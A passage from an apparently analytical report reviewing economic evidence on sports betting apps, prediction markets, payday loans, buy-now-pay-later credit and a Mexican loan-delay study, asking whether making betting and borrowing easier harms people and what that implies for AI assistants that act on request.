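The estimate for any legal betting barely changed, while the online estimate more than quadrupled. Both versions use data from the same years, so the change must come from how the researchers made the comparison. The October draft compared states that launched online betting with states that had no sports betting at all, so for many states it captured the combined effect of legalising betting and moving it online. The published comparison is meant to capture only the effect of moving online, so it should give a smaller number. Credit card delinquency fell slightly in the October draft, which Hollenbeck and colleagues attributed to banks cutting risky customers' credit limits, but according to Daily Citizen it rises by 27% in the later version.

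The two published estimates are also hard to reconcile. Most states with legal betting got apps within months of counters, and in the October draft about 91% of the money went through apps, so "any legal betting" mostly means betting with apps available. If apps led to a 12-point drop for the average person, it is odd that legalisation as a whole led to a drop of 0.7. The estimates use different comparison groups and need not match, but the gap is very wide. New York and Arkansas were exceptions that waited more than two years for apps, so a comparison of counters with apps may depend heavily on a few states.

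The average fall of 12 points in credit scores looks even larger when scaled to bettors. If it came only from the 3.1% of people who took up betting in Goss and Mangrum's data, each of them would have lost nearly 390 points. If it came instead from the 19% of Americans who use sports betting apps, according to a survey that Hollenbeck and colleagues cite, the loss would be about 63 points per user. Some of the damage could fall on people who never bet. According to the October draft, banks in states with online betting cut card limits by about 2.7%, and a lower limit can reduce a customer's score because the same balance takes up more of the limit.

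Goss and Mangrum used different credit records and found a much smaller effect. They estimate that the median score fell by 0.9 points in states with mobile betting (95% confidence interval about −2.4 to +0.6). A median can miss losses among people with the lowest scores, where *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* reports that the damage in the April 2025 draft was concentrated. Still, an average fall of about 1 to 3 points fits the rest of the evidence better than one of 12. The evidence that apps do more harm than betting counters is stronger than the evidence for how much more, because the online estimate for credit scores is the larger one in every version.

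### From the whole population to each new bettor

Goss and Mangrum found that legalisation raised the rate of delinquency, defined as being at least 90 days late on any debt, by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7%. They used a 5% sample of American credit reports and left out the first year after each launch, because it takes time for people to fall that far behind. Among people under 40, credit card delinquency rose by 1.02 points from 12.9%, and car loan delinquency by 0.55 points from 9.8%. They found no effect among people over 65.

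An increase of 0.31 points sounds small, but most people do not bet. If the whole increase comes from the people whom legalisation led to bet, then

0.31 ÷ 3.1% = 10 percentage points

By this calculation, one new bettor in ten fell seriously behind on a debt because of legalisation, which would nearly double their risk. This assumes that legalisation affected people's debts only through betting, and that the people who started betting were not already heading for debt problems.

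The same report offers a way to test it. Betting apps check where the phone is, and not where its owner lives, so people in a state without legal betting can drive over the border and bet. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the share of people betting rose by 0.44 points, about 14% as much as in legal states. Delinquency there rose by 0.18 points, 58% as much. Each new border bettor would then account for

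0.18 ÷ 0.44% ≈ 41 percentage points

(Rounding the border take-up to 15% of the direct effect gives 39.) Betting is unlikely to be four times as dangerous for people who have to drive to it. For credit card delinquency among people under 40, the result is impossible. That rate rose by 1.25 points near the border, and dividing by the average take-up of 0.44% gives 284 points. No delinquency rate can rise by more than 100 points. Young people bet more than average, but their take-up would have to be nearly three times the average just to bring the answer down to 100.

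Noise is part of the explanation. The 0.18 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, and its confidence interval also includes the 0.04 points that a 10-point effect would produce. But the under-40 card estimate does rule out zero, so noise can't easily explain it. Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states spend betting taxes on helplines and education, which border residents don't receive. Lacking these services might raise the harm per bettor, though hardly above 100%.

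Counting bettors by quarter also makes the divisor too small. Someone who bet heavily for six months, stopped and kept the debt drops out of the count. Surveys cited in the paper found that 10% to 15% of adults had bet online in the past year. If legalisation had drawn in 10% of adults at some point, the main figure would be 3 points instead of 10. And if something else pushed up delinquency near the borders, such as a regional downturn, it may have affected the legal states too. The 10-point figure is therefore a rough guide to how concentrated the harm could be. It does not measure what happens to a new bettor, and it is not a sound basis for forecasting what an easier way of betting would do.

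### Where the money came from

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that online betting reduced saving and did not displace other gambling or ordinary spending. The effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. The figures below come from *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*, a summary by BYU, where two of the study's five authors work. Among 184,000 households, net investment in brokerage accounts fell by 20% after legalisation. The people who bet the most cut their investment contributions by over half. Each dollar deposited with a bookmaker meant about 20 cents less in long-term savings.

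This estimate also changed a great deal before publication, though in the opposite direction to Hollenbeck's. CommonWealth Beacon's *Sports betting is soaking financially constrained households* reported from the first draft that each dollar bet reduced investment by roughly two dollars. By November 2024, Baker and colleagues had lowered the estimate to just under one dollar. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* (2026) still repeated the two-dollar figure in July, presenting it as the result of a separate study.

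The method behind the November 2024 figure is one reason for caution. Men place about three quarters of sports bets, so the researchers used the predicted gender of account holders to estimate how much betting resulted from legalisation. This works only if nothing else changed men's investing relative to women's in the same states at the same times. The estimate of the overall drop in investment does not depend on this method, and it rose from 14% to 20% between the drafts and publication.

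The present-bias model would predict a shift from saving to betting when betting gets easier and saving does not, because saving is an investment good, in the sense of the last section, and a bet is a temptation good. When the money comes from savings, a household can lose $50 a week for years without missing a bill or showing up in credit records. But households that already had little did show strain. In the November 2024 draft, credit card balances among financially constrained households rose by about $368 more than among others, and they overdrew their accounts more often. BYU's summary of the published version also reports that households with little savings added card debt and took on larger loan payments.

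McCarthy and colleagues found that richer people spent more on gambling but poorer people spent a larger share of what they earned. *Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) estimates that legalisation in nine states left another 284,000 households short of food, though this figure is a rough extrapolation from survey answers. The effect lasted three to five months at a time, during the American football season. This timing suggests that gambling was the cause, because a general economic decline would not follow the football calendar.

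### Helplines, suicide and violence

Calls to gambling helplines rose after online legalisation but apparently not after betting counters opened. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* summarises a 2026 study by Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal that found a 22.8% increase after online legalisation. *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024), an earlier version of the study of 1.2 million people, also found that calls rose and that more people spent more than set fractions of their income on gambling.

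Ozer and colleagues report that suicides rose with online betting, especially among young, unmarried men with less education, but Taylor and colleagues found no clear rise. Suicide is rare and state totals vary from year to year for many reasons, so Taylor and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect, and Ozer and colleagues could have found a chance pattern.

Helpline calls are easier to count but harder to interpret. Betting advertisements carry the helpline's number, so calls can rise just because more people have seen it. The textbook chapter notes that betting counters were advertised too, and calls did not change. But bookmakers advertised the apps far more. Goss and Mangrum partly attribute the jump in deposits after 2020 to companies' heavy spending on platforms and advertising. Separating the effect of advertising is especially hard in Ontario, which opened its online market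 to private companies and allowed them to advertise in the same month, April 2022. *The Rise of Online Betting in Ontario* found an increase in helpline calls about online gambling and none in calls about the other games it examined, but nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

Ontario's change covered online casinos as well as sports betting. A casino game on a phone takes seconds and can be played at any time, without waiting for a match, so if ease causes harm, online casinos should cause more harm than sports betting. There is little direct evidence on this. The American states that allow online casinos generally allow online sports betting too, so Taylor and colleagues could compare sports betting with and without casinos, but could not observe casinos on their own.

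*Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (Arnesen and Matsuzawa, 2025) used police data from 2011 to 2022 to study violence against partners after a home team unexpectedly lost. Such upsets are close to random, so violence after them should not reflect slow changes in a state's economy or policing. The study found that legal betting strengthened the link between these losses and violence. A fan who has also lost money has more to be angry about. Because the victim need not have placed a bet, the finding is an unusually strong argument for obstacles, even among people who think adults should be free to lose their own money. However, police records miss unreported violence, and the result concerns legalisation as a whole, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from betting becoming easier.

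### What else the apps changed

Moving betting from a counter to a phone saved people a trip, and *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* lists several other changes. The app is available at work and at two in the morning. It sends notifications, so the bookmaker can prompt people to bet. It takes money straight from a bank account. It also offers bets on the next play as well as on the final score, which shortens the wait for a result from hours to seconds.

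Bookmakers also sell a different mix of bets. A parlay combines several predictions and pays only if all come true. In the few states that publish the figures, parlays bring in 60% to 75% of bookmakers' revenue from only 25% to 35% of the money bet, according to Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting*. Some of the harm that seems to come from easier betting may therefore come from parlays, which are a worse deal for bettors.

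An assistant that places bets on request saves the user effort, but it doesn't necessarily send notifications or recommend parlays. An assistant run by a bookmaker may well do both, as betting apps do. The comparison between betting counters and betting apps is therefore a better guide to the effects of a bookmaker's assistant than to those of a general-purpose one.

### The case that betting did little harm

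The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), an American think tank, looked for financial harm in state totals and found none. Between 2019 and 2024, consumer bankruptcies fell by 40% in states that adopted mobile betting early, compared with 34% nationally. Credit scores in those states rose by 1.8%, about the same as everywhere else. Gambling of all kinds made up 1.07% of consumer spending in 2017 and 1.04% in 2024.

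These totals cannot rule out modest harm. Bankruptcies fell during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to betting, and the early adopters may have had other advantages. According to the Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet*, bookmakers took in roughly $17 billion in 2025. That is less than a tenth of 1% of American consumer spending, so a flat total could hide serious losses for a few million people.

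The totals are harder to reconcile with the largest estimates. A rise of 1.8% is about 13 points. If online betting had cut the average score by 12 points, the early adopters would have improved almost twice as much as the nation without it, and nobody has explained why. Goss and Mangrum also found no increase in bankruptcy, which gives the think tank some support. Their measure counts everyone with a bankruptcy still on their credit report, so it responds more slowly than new filings and does not refute the 25% increase in Hollenbeck's study. However, no second dataset has confirmed that increase.

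Individual bettors often seem to be doing fine financially. *Online sports gambling and financial wellbeing in the United States* (Fulford, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey from early 2025. Online sports bettors had higher incomes than other people, and Fulford found no statistical link between betting and lower financial wellbeing or trouble paying bills. But bettors were more likely to carry card debt from month to month, and a third gambled at an intensity that could indicate a problem. A survey at one point in time cannot show what bettors' finances would have been without betting, and their higher incomes may hide some of the damage.

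*Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020), a study from Kenya, comes closer to showing cause and effect because it used luck as a natural experiment. People who happened to get more of their jackpot predictions right one week bet more the next, so the researchers could examine how this extra betting affected their finances. They found no evidence that it led to more debt. However, people who raise their stakes after a win may borrow less than people who are chasing a loss.

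Hollenbeck and colleagues agree that many bettors, possibly most, enjoy it harmlessly. They add that legalisation moves existing betting out of black markets, where nobody regulates or taxes it. None of these studies measures the value of the enjoyment, and the tenfold rise in deposits doesn't measure it either, because people also spend more on things they will regret. But even if the 10-point figure were right, nine new bettors in ten would not have fallen behind on a debt because of legalisation. Their enjoyment is a benefit, as is the time saved by people who used to drive to a casino, and a policy that makes betting harder for everyone reduces both benefits.

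### Putting friction back

The border counties give some idea of how having to travel affects betting. People there can open an account during one visit to a legal state and return whenever they want to bet. Take-up was about a seventh of that in legal states, and the rise in deposits shrank with distance until it vanished at around 60 miles. But Goss and Mangrum found that border bettors deposited about as much each as bettors in legal states in the early months after a neighbouring state legalised.

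That casts some doubt on the idea that hassle protects people. The drive put off most potential bettors, including many who would have bet a little and enjoyed it, but the most committed went anyway. If the border estimates of delinquency are roughly right, the drive reduced betting much more than it reduced harm. Those estimates are noisy, so this is only a possibility, but it is what Bernheim and Rangel's model of cravings would predict for an obstacle that works like a price.

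Norway banned banknotes in slot machines in 2006 and removed the machines in July 2007. It then let the state gambling company install a smaller number that require a player card and limit losses. The Norwegian researcher Ingeborg Lund surveyed machine players before and after the removal. Afterwards they gambled less and reported fewer problems, with little sign that they had moved to other games or illegal machines. The survey had no comparison country. Few Norwegians could then open a casino on their phones, so a ban today might send more of them to other kinds of gambling.

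In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum bet on the roulette-style terminals in betting shops from £100 to £2. Players moved some of their money to the terminals' slot games, which already had a £2 limit. A player who switches to a game where they lose money more slowly still benefits from the rule, but less than the fall in roulette betting would suggest.

Limits on losses would affect fewer people than a ban or a requirement to travel to bet. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* simulates 50,000 potential bettors. The heaviest 1% of those who bet supply 24% of the bookmakers' revenue. A cap that only they would reach costs the industry nearly 12% of its revenue, and one that affects the heaviest 5% costs it about 30%. Although these bettors are simulated, the pattern explains why gambling companies can fiercely oppose a rule that leaves 95% of their customers alone.

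### Prediction markets

Since 2025, Americans in states without legal sports betting have been able to bet on sports through prediction markets. These markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event such as a particular football result happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Their operators claim that federal regulation overrides state gambling law, and the Manhattan Institute notes that they offer sports contracts in the states that still prohibit betting. Monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026, much of it on sports, according to Semafor. Trading volume includes contracts that people resell before the event, so it overstates the amount at risk compared with ordinary bets.

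No state legislature voted for this access effect, and the contracts are also easy to buy. The American Institute for Boys and Men points out that many Americans now manage their retirement savings and their sports bets in the same app. A saver who skips a deposit to place a bet no longer has to switch apps. In *Retail Betting Markets*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2026) describe sports betting, prediction markets and small investors' options trading as converging, partly because companies choose the rules that favour them most.

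The markets also make the comparison between states less reliable. Hollenbeck's data end in June 2023 and Baker's draft used data to September 2023, so people in both studies' comparison states had no legal way to bet online. Goss and Mangrum's spending data run to September 2025 but count only deposits with sportsbooks. If people in the comparison states were losing money on sports contracts by then, their debts would make legalisation look less harmful than it was.

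## Natural experiments and trials: payday loans and instant credit

Most gambling studies compare whole states, but research on payday loans can often use regression discontinuity because lenders keep records of everyone who applies, including the people they refuse. Even with this advantage, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the loans hurt the people who take them.

### How a payday loan works

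A payday loan is a small loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. Melzer (2011), in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, describes the usual American terms as $200 to $1,000 for two to four weeks, at a fee of $15 to $20 per $100. The borrower shows a pay slip, a bank statement and identification, and leaves a cheque dated for payday. Very poor people rarely qualify, because lenders want borrowers to have a job and a bank account.

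Suppose someone borrows $300 for two weeks at a fee of $45, about the price given in *Payday Loans and Consumer Financial Health* (Bhutta 2013). On payday they can't spare $345, so they pay the fee to renew the loan for another two weeks, and they do the same on the next payday.

| Day | What the borrower does | Paid that day | Fees paid so far | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Borrows $300 | $0 | $0 | $345, due on day 14 |
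| 14 | Renews | $45 | $45 | $345, due on day 28 |
| 28 | Renews again | $45 | $90 | $345, due on day 42 |
| 42 | Repays | $345 | $135 | $0 |

The borrower has paid $135 to use $300 for six weeks, and the first $90 did not reduce the debt. The annual rate is 15% × 26 = 390%. To a present-biased borrower with β = 0.6 who expects to repay next time, renewing on day 14 feels like it costs $45 + 0.6 × $345 = $252, compared with $345 for repaying. The borrower faces the same choice on day 28.

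Repeat borrowing is normal among payday loan customers. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt found in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (2019) that British customers took out an average of six loans in 2013.

### On either side of a lender's cutoff

About 80% of British payday loans came from online applications, and the money could arrive within minutes. Gathergood and colleagues obtained records of about 99% of the loans issued in 2012 and 2013 and matched them to borrowers' credit files. Lenders gave each applicant a score and refused those below a cutoff that applicants did not know. First-time applicants just above the cutoff were 45 percentage points more likely to get a loan from any lender within a week than those just below it. The gap was less than 100 points because some applicants who passed then failed another check, and some who were refused by one lender borrowed from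 another.

To find the effect of the loan itself, the researchers divided the jump in a later outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of getting a loan. For example, if missed payments jumped by 14 points and the chance of getting a loan jumped by 45 points, the loan would have raised missed payments by about 14 ÷ 0.45 = 31 points among people whose loan depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

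In the first month or so, people who got a payday loan were a little less likely to exceed their overdraft limit and had less other debt in default. The effect reversed once repayment fell due. Six to twelve months after applying, they were 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on some other debt, a rise of 67%, and 13 points more likely to have exceeded their overdraft limit, a rise of a third. In the first six months they made about 50% more applications for other credit, perhaps because the first approval encouraged them or because lenders began to market to them. Britain has capped the cost of payday loans and limited renewals since January 2015, so the harm may be smaller now.

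Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, used the same method on 145,159 people who first applied to a Texas lender between 2000 and 2004. Their main estimate is that getting a loan nearly doubled the annual bankruptcy rate. Other versions of the calculation gave increases from 21% to 185%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The estimates rest on few bankruptcies. Among the applicants closest to the cutoff, about 97 of the 1,958 above it filed within two years, against 42 of the 1,370 below it.

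It is odd that a loan of about $300 could bankrupt anyone. Skiba and Tobacman are most convinced by the explanation that the fees drained cash from households already in difficulty. They add that bankruptcy may help some of these people by giving them a fresh start.

The same two economists found no harm in a study with Neil Bhutta, *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, 2015). They matched a payday lender's records to credit files and compared applicants around a cutoff. They describe the long-run effect on credit scores and other measures of financial well-being as "a precise zero".

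The two American results conflict less than they seem. If two extra borrowers in every hundred go bankrupt and each loses 100 points, the average score falls by only two points. Many applicants also had such poor credit histories that their scores could not fall much further. The British results are harder to reconcile with a finding of no effect, because getting a loan there lowered the average score by 26 points, in addition to a general fall of 32. British scores are a rough measure, but the missed payments also suggest a harmful effect.

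### How far away the lender is

Other studies use state borders. Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York banned payday lending from 1996 to 2001, the period Melzer studied, while neighbours such as Pennsylvania and New Hampshire came to allow it. Melzer compared families near those borders with families deeper inside the same state. Among families with incomes of $15,000 to $50,000, who make up most payday borrowers, living near a lender raised the share who had difficulty paying the mortgage, rent or utility bills by 25%. Families whose incomes made them unlikely customers showed no such difference.

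Melzer also found that people near the border put off medical care more often. This effect mostly disappeared when he compared income groups within the same county, but the result for bills still held.

Bhutta applied the border method to credit records from a later period, when more states changed their laws. He found little or no effect on credit scores, new delinquencies or overdrawn credit lines. Looking separately at people who resembled payday customers did not change his overall conclusion. But Melzer used survey answers, which can reveal hardship that credit records miss, such as a family's struggle to find rent that it eventually pays.

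The American military allows a cleaner comparison because it decides where its members live. Carter and Skimmyhorn (2017), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, found few adverse effects on soldiers who had access to payday loans. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, access did not lead the Army to discharge more soldiers or deny more security clearances because of bad credit. Melzer cites a study of Air Force personnel that found worse job performance and readiness near payday lenders. Both findings could be right, since a distracted airman can perform worse without being discharged.

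### Emergencies, bans and caps

Payday lenders argue that their loans get people through emergencies, and research on natural disasters supports them. Bhutta reports that in one study, access to payday loans cut foreclosures after disasters by more than 20%. Gathergood and colleagues cite another study in which the loans helped households cope with emergencies caused by bad weather.

Some people have also fared worse after losing access. According to Melzer's summary, the economist Jonathan Zinman found that people rated their finances as worse after Oregon restricted payday lending. Other researchers found that people in Georgia and North Carolina bounced more cheques after those states banned the loans.

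Baugh (2015), in *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, found the opposite for bounced cheques. In August 2013 the US Department of Justice pressed banks to stop serving unlicensed online payday lenders, and 26 of the 39 lenders in Baugh's data shut down, most of them within two months. Using bank records for 13,353 households that had borrowed online earlier that year, Baugh compared customers of the lenders that closed with customers of those that stayed open. In states where payday lending was illegal, which made a replacement hard to find, the affected households borrowed $136 a month less than the comparison group, bounced 17% fewer cheques and spent 3% more on consumption. The gains lasted more than a year.

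Baugh's evidence on this point is stronger than the evidence from the state bans because he could see who borrowed and what happened in their accounts. But the lenders that closed were unlicensed and made larger loans than the others, so losing one of them may have helped borrowers more than losing a licensed lender would.

States can also eliminate payday loans by capping interest rates. Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota each introduced a 36% cap between 2016 and 2022. The Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!*, which supports the Illinois law, reports that the state had 518 licensed payday shops in 2011 and now has none, and that consumer lending there has remained robust.

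Credit did shrink for the riskiest borrowers. *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, followed the tenth of people with the lowest credit scores in the three states. Five quarters after the caps, they owed about $2,000 less than similar people elsewhere but fell behind on their debts just as often. The researchers conclude that the caps' benefits are doubtful. However, the result also weakens the case that these borrowers needed the extra credit, since they did not fall behind more often without it.

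People who lost access to cash loans may have managed by making sacrifices that credit files don't record. *The Effect of Liquidity Constraints on Labor Supply* found that when interest ceilings shut people out of this market, they worked about 0.4 hours more a week and took less personal leave. The extra pay was less than the amount of many small loans, so they must have found other ways to cope as well.

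### A randomised trial in Nigeria

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of how app-based loans affect people's lives. A Nigerian lender approved half of 46,937 new applicants whatever their credit score, while the other half had to pass the usual cutoff. First loans were about $3 to $35. Loans were typically due after 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month.

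After about three months, the researchers interviewed applicants by phone. Among people who would otherwise have failed the cutoff, automatic approval raised borrowing by $30 and well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. Programmes that give people cash, usually far more than $30, improve mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. The researchers found no significant change in income, spending, savings or the ability to cope with shocks, and a larger first loan did not help more. They suggest that part of the benefit may come from knowing that one can borrow again if needed.

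The effect is surprisingly large for so little money. The analysis covers only 1,618 people, or 3.4% of those in the trial, and slightly more people dropped out of the group with automatic approval. The researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this, but weighting cannot account for everything that makes people agree to a phone survey. The lender was also fairly lenient. It charged no late fee, and customers who defaulted lost only the chance to borrow from it again.

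### Which explanations hold up

Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. British borrowers also looked better off at first, and the Nigerian borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit when Björkegren and colleagues surveyed them. But longer-term studies don't always find harm. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of phone loans in Kenya that found small benefits, particularly in coping with shocks, among people who had had accounts for at least 18 months. The Kenyan loans cost 7.5% a month, about half the lowest rate in Nigeria and far less than a payday loan.

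The cutoff studies also cover different kinds of applicants. In Texas only 17% scored below the cutoff, so the people near it were among the weakest applicants, while the British cutoff fell near the middle. Yet the American evidence shows less damage to credit scores than the British evidence, which we wouldn't expect if weak applicants always suffered most. Within Britain, the harm shrank as scores rose, and borrowers in the top tenth exceeded their overdraft limits less often than similar people without a loan. That comparison is only a correlation, because someone with a good score who applies for a payday loan is in an unusual situation.

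How heavily people borrow may matter more than how much they earn. In Baugh's data, the heaviest borrowers benefited from losing a lender, light borrowers did not, and high and low earners responded alike. A study of mostly occasional borrowers could therefore find no effect while a study with many repeat borrowers found harm, even if the loans worked the same way in both.

It also matters what borrowers spend the money on. About half of the extra spending Baugh found after people borrowed went on predictable bills such as mortgages, car loans and insurance, rather than on emergencies or temptations. A loan to cover these bills only moves the shortfall to the next payday and adds a fee. Baugh also found unusually high gambling in the week after borrowing. Gathergood and colleagues cite research on American military personnel which found that access to payday loans helped them spread their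 spending between paydays, but also led them to buy more temptation goods such as alcohol and electronics.

There is little evidence that the internet caused the harm in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues discuss another British study of a lender that operated through shops. Applicants' credit scores fell whether or not they got the loan, and the loan itself had no further effect. However, that lender had about 2% of the market, its loans ran for six months, and the researchers could not see whether the people it refused borrowed elsewhere.

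Online lending may do more damage when lenders collect the money than when they lend it. British online lenders could repeatedly try to collect from a borrower's bank account at almost no cost, while American lenders typically had to send someone to a bank branch for each attempt. Gathergood and colleagues think this may partly explain why the loans pushed British borrowers over their overdraft limits. The lender's trip to the branch was a friction that happened to protect borrowers.

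Emergencies and repeat use together explain more of the conflict between the findings than any other pair of factors. A loan can help a borrower who needs to fix a broken boiler and repays it on payday, but it can harm one who keeps renewing it for months to cover ordinary bills.

### Whether borrowers see it coming

Someone who borrows $300 for two weeks but takes six weeks to repay it pays $135 in fees instead of the $45 they expected. If they knew from the start that this was likely, the loan may still have been worth it to them.

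Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman studied these expectations in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022). As Björkegren and colleagues summarise it, inexperienced American borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future, and the error shrank with experience. This suggests that it is mainly new borrowers who are surprised by how much they borrow. People who have renewed many times may know they will do so again, and may borrow because they are present-biased or have no cheaper option.

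The Nigerian applicants, by contrast, overestimated how likely they were to borrow. On average they put the chance that they would borrow from the lender in the next 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did. Of the customers surveyed, 94% had no regrets about taking out a loan, so few of these loans look impulsive.

Warnings are a weak safeguard for both groups. Experienced borrowers learn little from them, and warnings can backfire with others. In a study from Malawi that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people who received more information about the high fees and the risks of default wanted the loans more. A limit on renewals, like Britain's, does not depend on what borrowers foresee, but it also stops the occasional person from renewing when a second emergency closely follows the first.

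### Credit at the checkout

Buy now, pay later (BNPL) lets a shopper split a purchase into a few instalments at checkout, usually without interest. Unlike a payday borrower, who has to decide to look for a loan, the shopper has only decided to buy something and finds the loan listed among the ways to pay.

deHaan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later*, used banking data for 10.6 million Americans. New BNPL users soon paid more in overdraft charges and in credit card interest and fees than people who did not use it. The trade outlet Payments Dive reported that in the 2022 version of the study, late fees on credit cards rose too.

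People may start using BNPL because they have just lost a job, and the job loss could cause the overdrafts by itself. The Atlanta Fed's *Consumer Research Finds an Association between BNPL and Overdrafts* (2023) raised this objection, quoting a warning from deHaan and colleagues. In the published version of their study, deHaan and colleagues try to answer it by using people's shopping habits from before they adopted BNPL. Those habits affect how often people see the offer, and a later job loss cannot have changed them. This strengthens the case that BNPL causes some of the charges, but doesn't settle it, because people who favour certain shops may also handle money differently.

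There is better evidence that instant credit makes people spend more. *Buy Now Pay Later*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used the roll-out of BNPL to study how shoppers respond to credit. Total spending rose, and a larger share of it went to retailers, even among people who did not appear short of cash. The paper calls this a "liquidity flypaper effect" because credit offered at a shop's checkout tends to increase retail spending, even though people could in theory use the cash it frees for anything.

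Extra spending is not necessarily a loss. The New York Fed found in 2024 that financially fragile people use buy now, pay later (BNPL) more like short-term credit, while well-off people use it more like an interest-free loan (Fortune, 2024). The well-off users may simply have found a cheaper way to pay.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, began to regulate buy now, pay later credit on 15 July 2026, under terms set out in *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026). The market had grown from £0.06 billion in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, and a fifth of adults had used this credit in a 12-month period. Lenders must now check that a customer can afford to repay before every agreement, even for less than £50. They must also explain the key terms beforehand and support customers who get into difficulty. Shops that lend their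 own money remain exempt.

The FCA expects fewer BNPL transactions as a result. Some people will buy later, use savings or not buy at all. Others will switch to a different kind of credit and may pay interest they would have avoided with BNPL.

Retail Banker International calls the new paperwork "documentary friction", but most customers may barely notice it. An automated check can take seconds and stops only those who fail it. The FCA also trimmed what lenders must show customers up front. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, lenders no longer have to include the right to withdraw from the agreement, because the regulator worried that too much information makes it harder to decide.

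The European Union puts more emphasis on second thoughts. Its new consumer credit directive covers BNPL and loans below €200, as the European Parliament explains in its summary, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Customers have a cooling-off right, which lets them cancel for some time after the agreement takes effect. The consultancy Projective Group notes that lenders who give the required information less than a day before the customer signs must send a written reminder of this right within seven days. Lenders can avoid the reminder by allowing a day's thought, but at a checkout nearly all will presumably send it. A customer who changes their mind then has to act to undo the purchase, which a waiting period would not require.

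### Getting a loan and getting it faster

Nearly all of this research measures the effect of access to loans, whether it used a cutoff, a ban, a price cap or, in Nigeria, random approval. British applicants just above and below the cutoff filled in the same quick online forms, so the 31-point rise in missed payments is the effect of getting the money. This comparison cannot show what would happen if an assistant filled in the form, or if getting a loan took ten seconds instead of ten minutes.

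A few results come closer to showing an effect of ease. All the families in Melzer's study could legally drive to a lender in the next state, but some had to go farther than others. The effect on unpaid bills was larger in counties where more people already commuted across the border, which made the trip easier for them. This fits the idea that ease alone can do harm, although Bhutta's border comparisons found little effect.

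Baugh's households faced a smaller obstacle. The three largest online lenders in his data never closed, so people who lost their lender could, in principle, have found another website in minutes. Yet the average borrowing of those who lost their lender fell from about $250 a month to $50, while that of the surviving lenders' customers fell from $180 to $100. Baugh infers that some friction kept people from switching. In states that banned payday loans, the remaining lenders probably would not serve them, so the obstacle was access. Elsewhere it may have been only the effort of finding and joining a new lender, which an AI agent could handle in one request.

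Buy now, pay later (BNPL) made borrowing easier for people who already had a credit card. Spending also rose among people with no shortage of cash, which is hard to explain by access to credit alone. But BNPL also charges no interest and splits the price into smaller payments, and either could increase spending even if borrowing took the same effort. A Mexican study of loan delivery speed avoids both problems because only the waiting time changed.

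## Studies in which only the waiting time changed

The Mexican lender advertised loans in "minutes", but the money often took hours to arrive because an employee sent it out in batches. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina used those batches in *Too Fast, Too Furious* (2023) to measure how a longer wait affects people already approved for the same kind of loan on the same terms.

### A loan that arrives ten hours later

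The loans ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 pesos, about $75 to $150, and ran for 7 to 30 days at annual rates of up to 479%. Customers applied online and found out in the same session whether they had provisional approval. Staff then processed the application, phoning new customers to check their identity, and added the loan to a spreadsheet. Two to four times a day, an employee sent the spreadsheet to the bank, which paid out every loan on it at once.

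Suppose one person applies at 2:00 and another at 2:30, each application takes an hour to process, and the employee sends a batch at 3:15. The first person gets the money that afternoon, while the second may wait until morning. The batches went out at different times each day and customers did not know about them, so nobody could time an application to catch one. People who applied just before and just after a cutoff should be alike, and any difference in repayment should come from the wait.

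The lender's records did not include the cutoffs, so Burlando and colleagues reconstructed the batches from the times when money reached customers' accounts and treated the latest application in each batch as its cutoff. That creates a bias, because an application that arrived in time but took long to process would miss the batch and appear to have arrived late, and such applications may come from weaker borrowers. The researchers therefore dropped the last application in each batch and all those from the next 20 minutes. In the remaining 11,512 loans, they found no significant differences in age, income or credit score between borrowers on either side of the cutoff. Any remaining bias would put weaker borrowers in the delayed group and make the delay look worse than it was.

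Missing a batch added 9.8 hours on average, which roughly doubled the wait, and raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points. Borrowers defaulted on 26.7% of the loans in the sample, so the likelihood of default fell by

5.6 ÷ 26.7 = 21%

The standard error of 2.4 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 10.3 points, or a relative fall in default of 3% to 39%. At the central estimate, about 6 in 100 borrowers repaid because of the delay, while 21 still defaulted.

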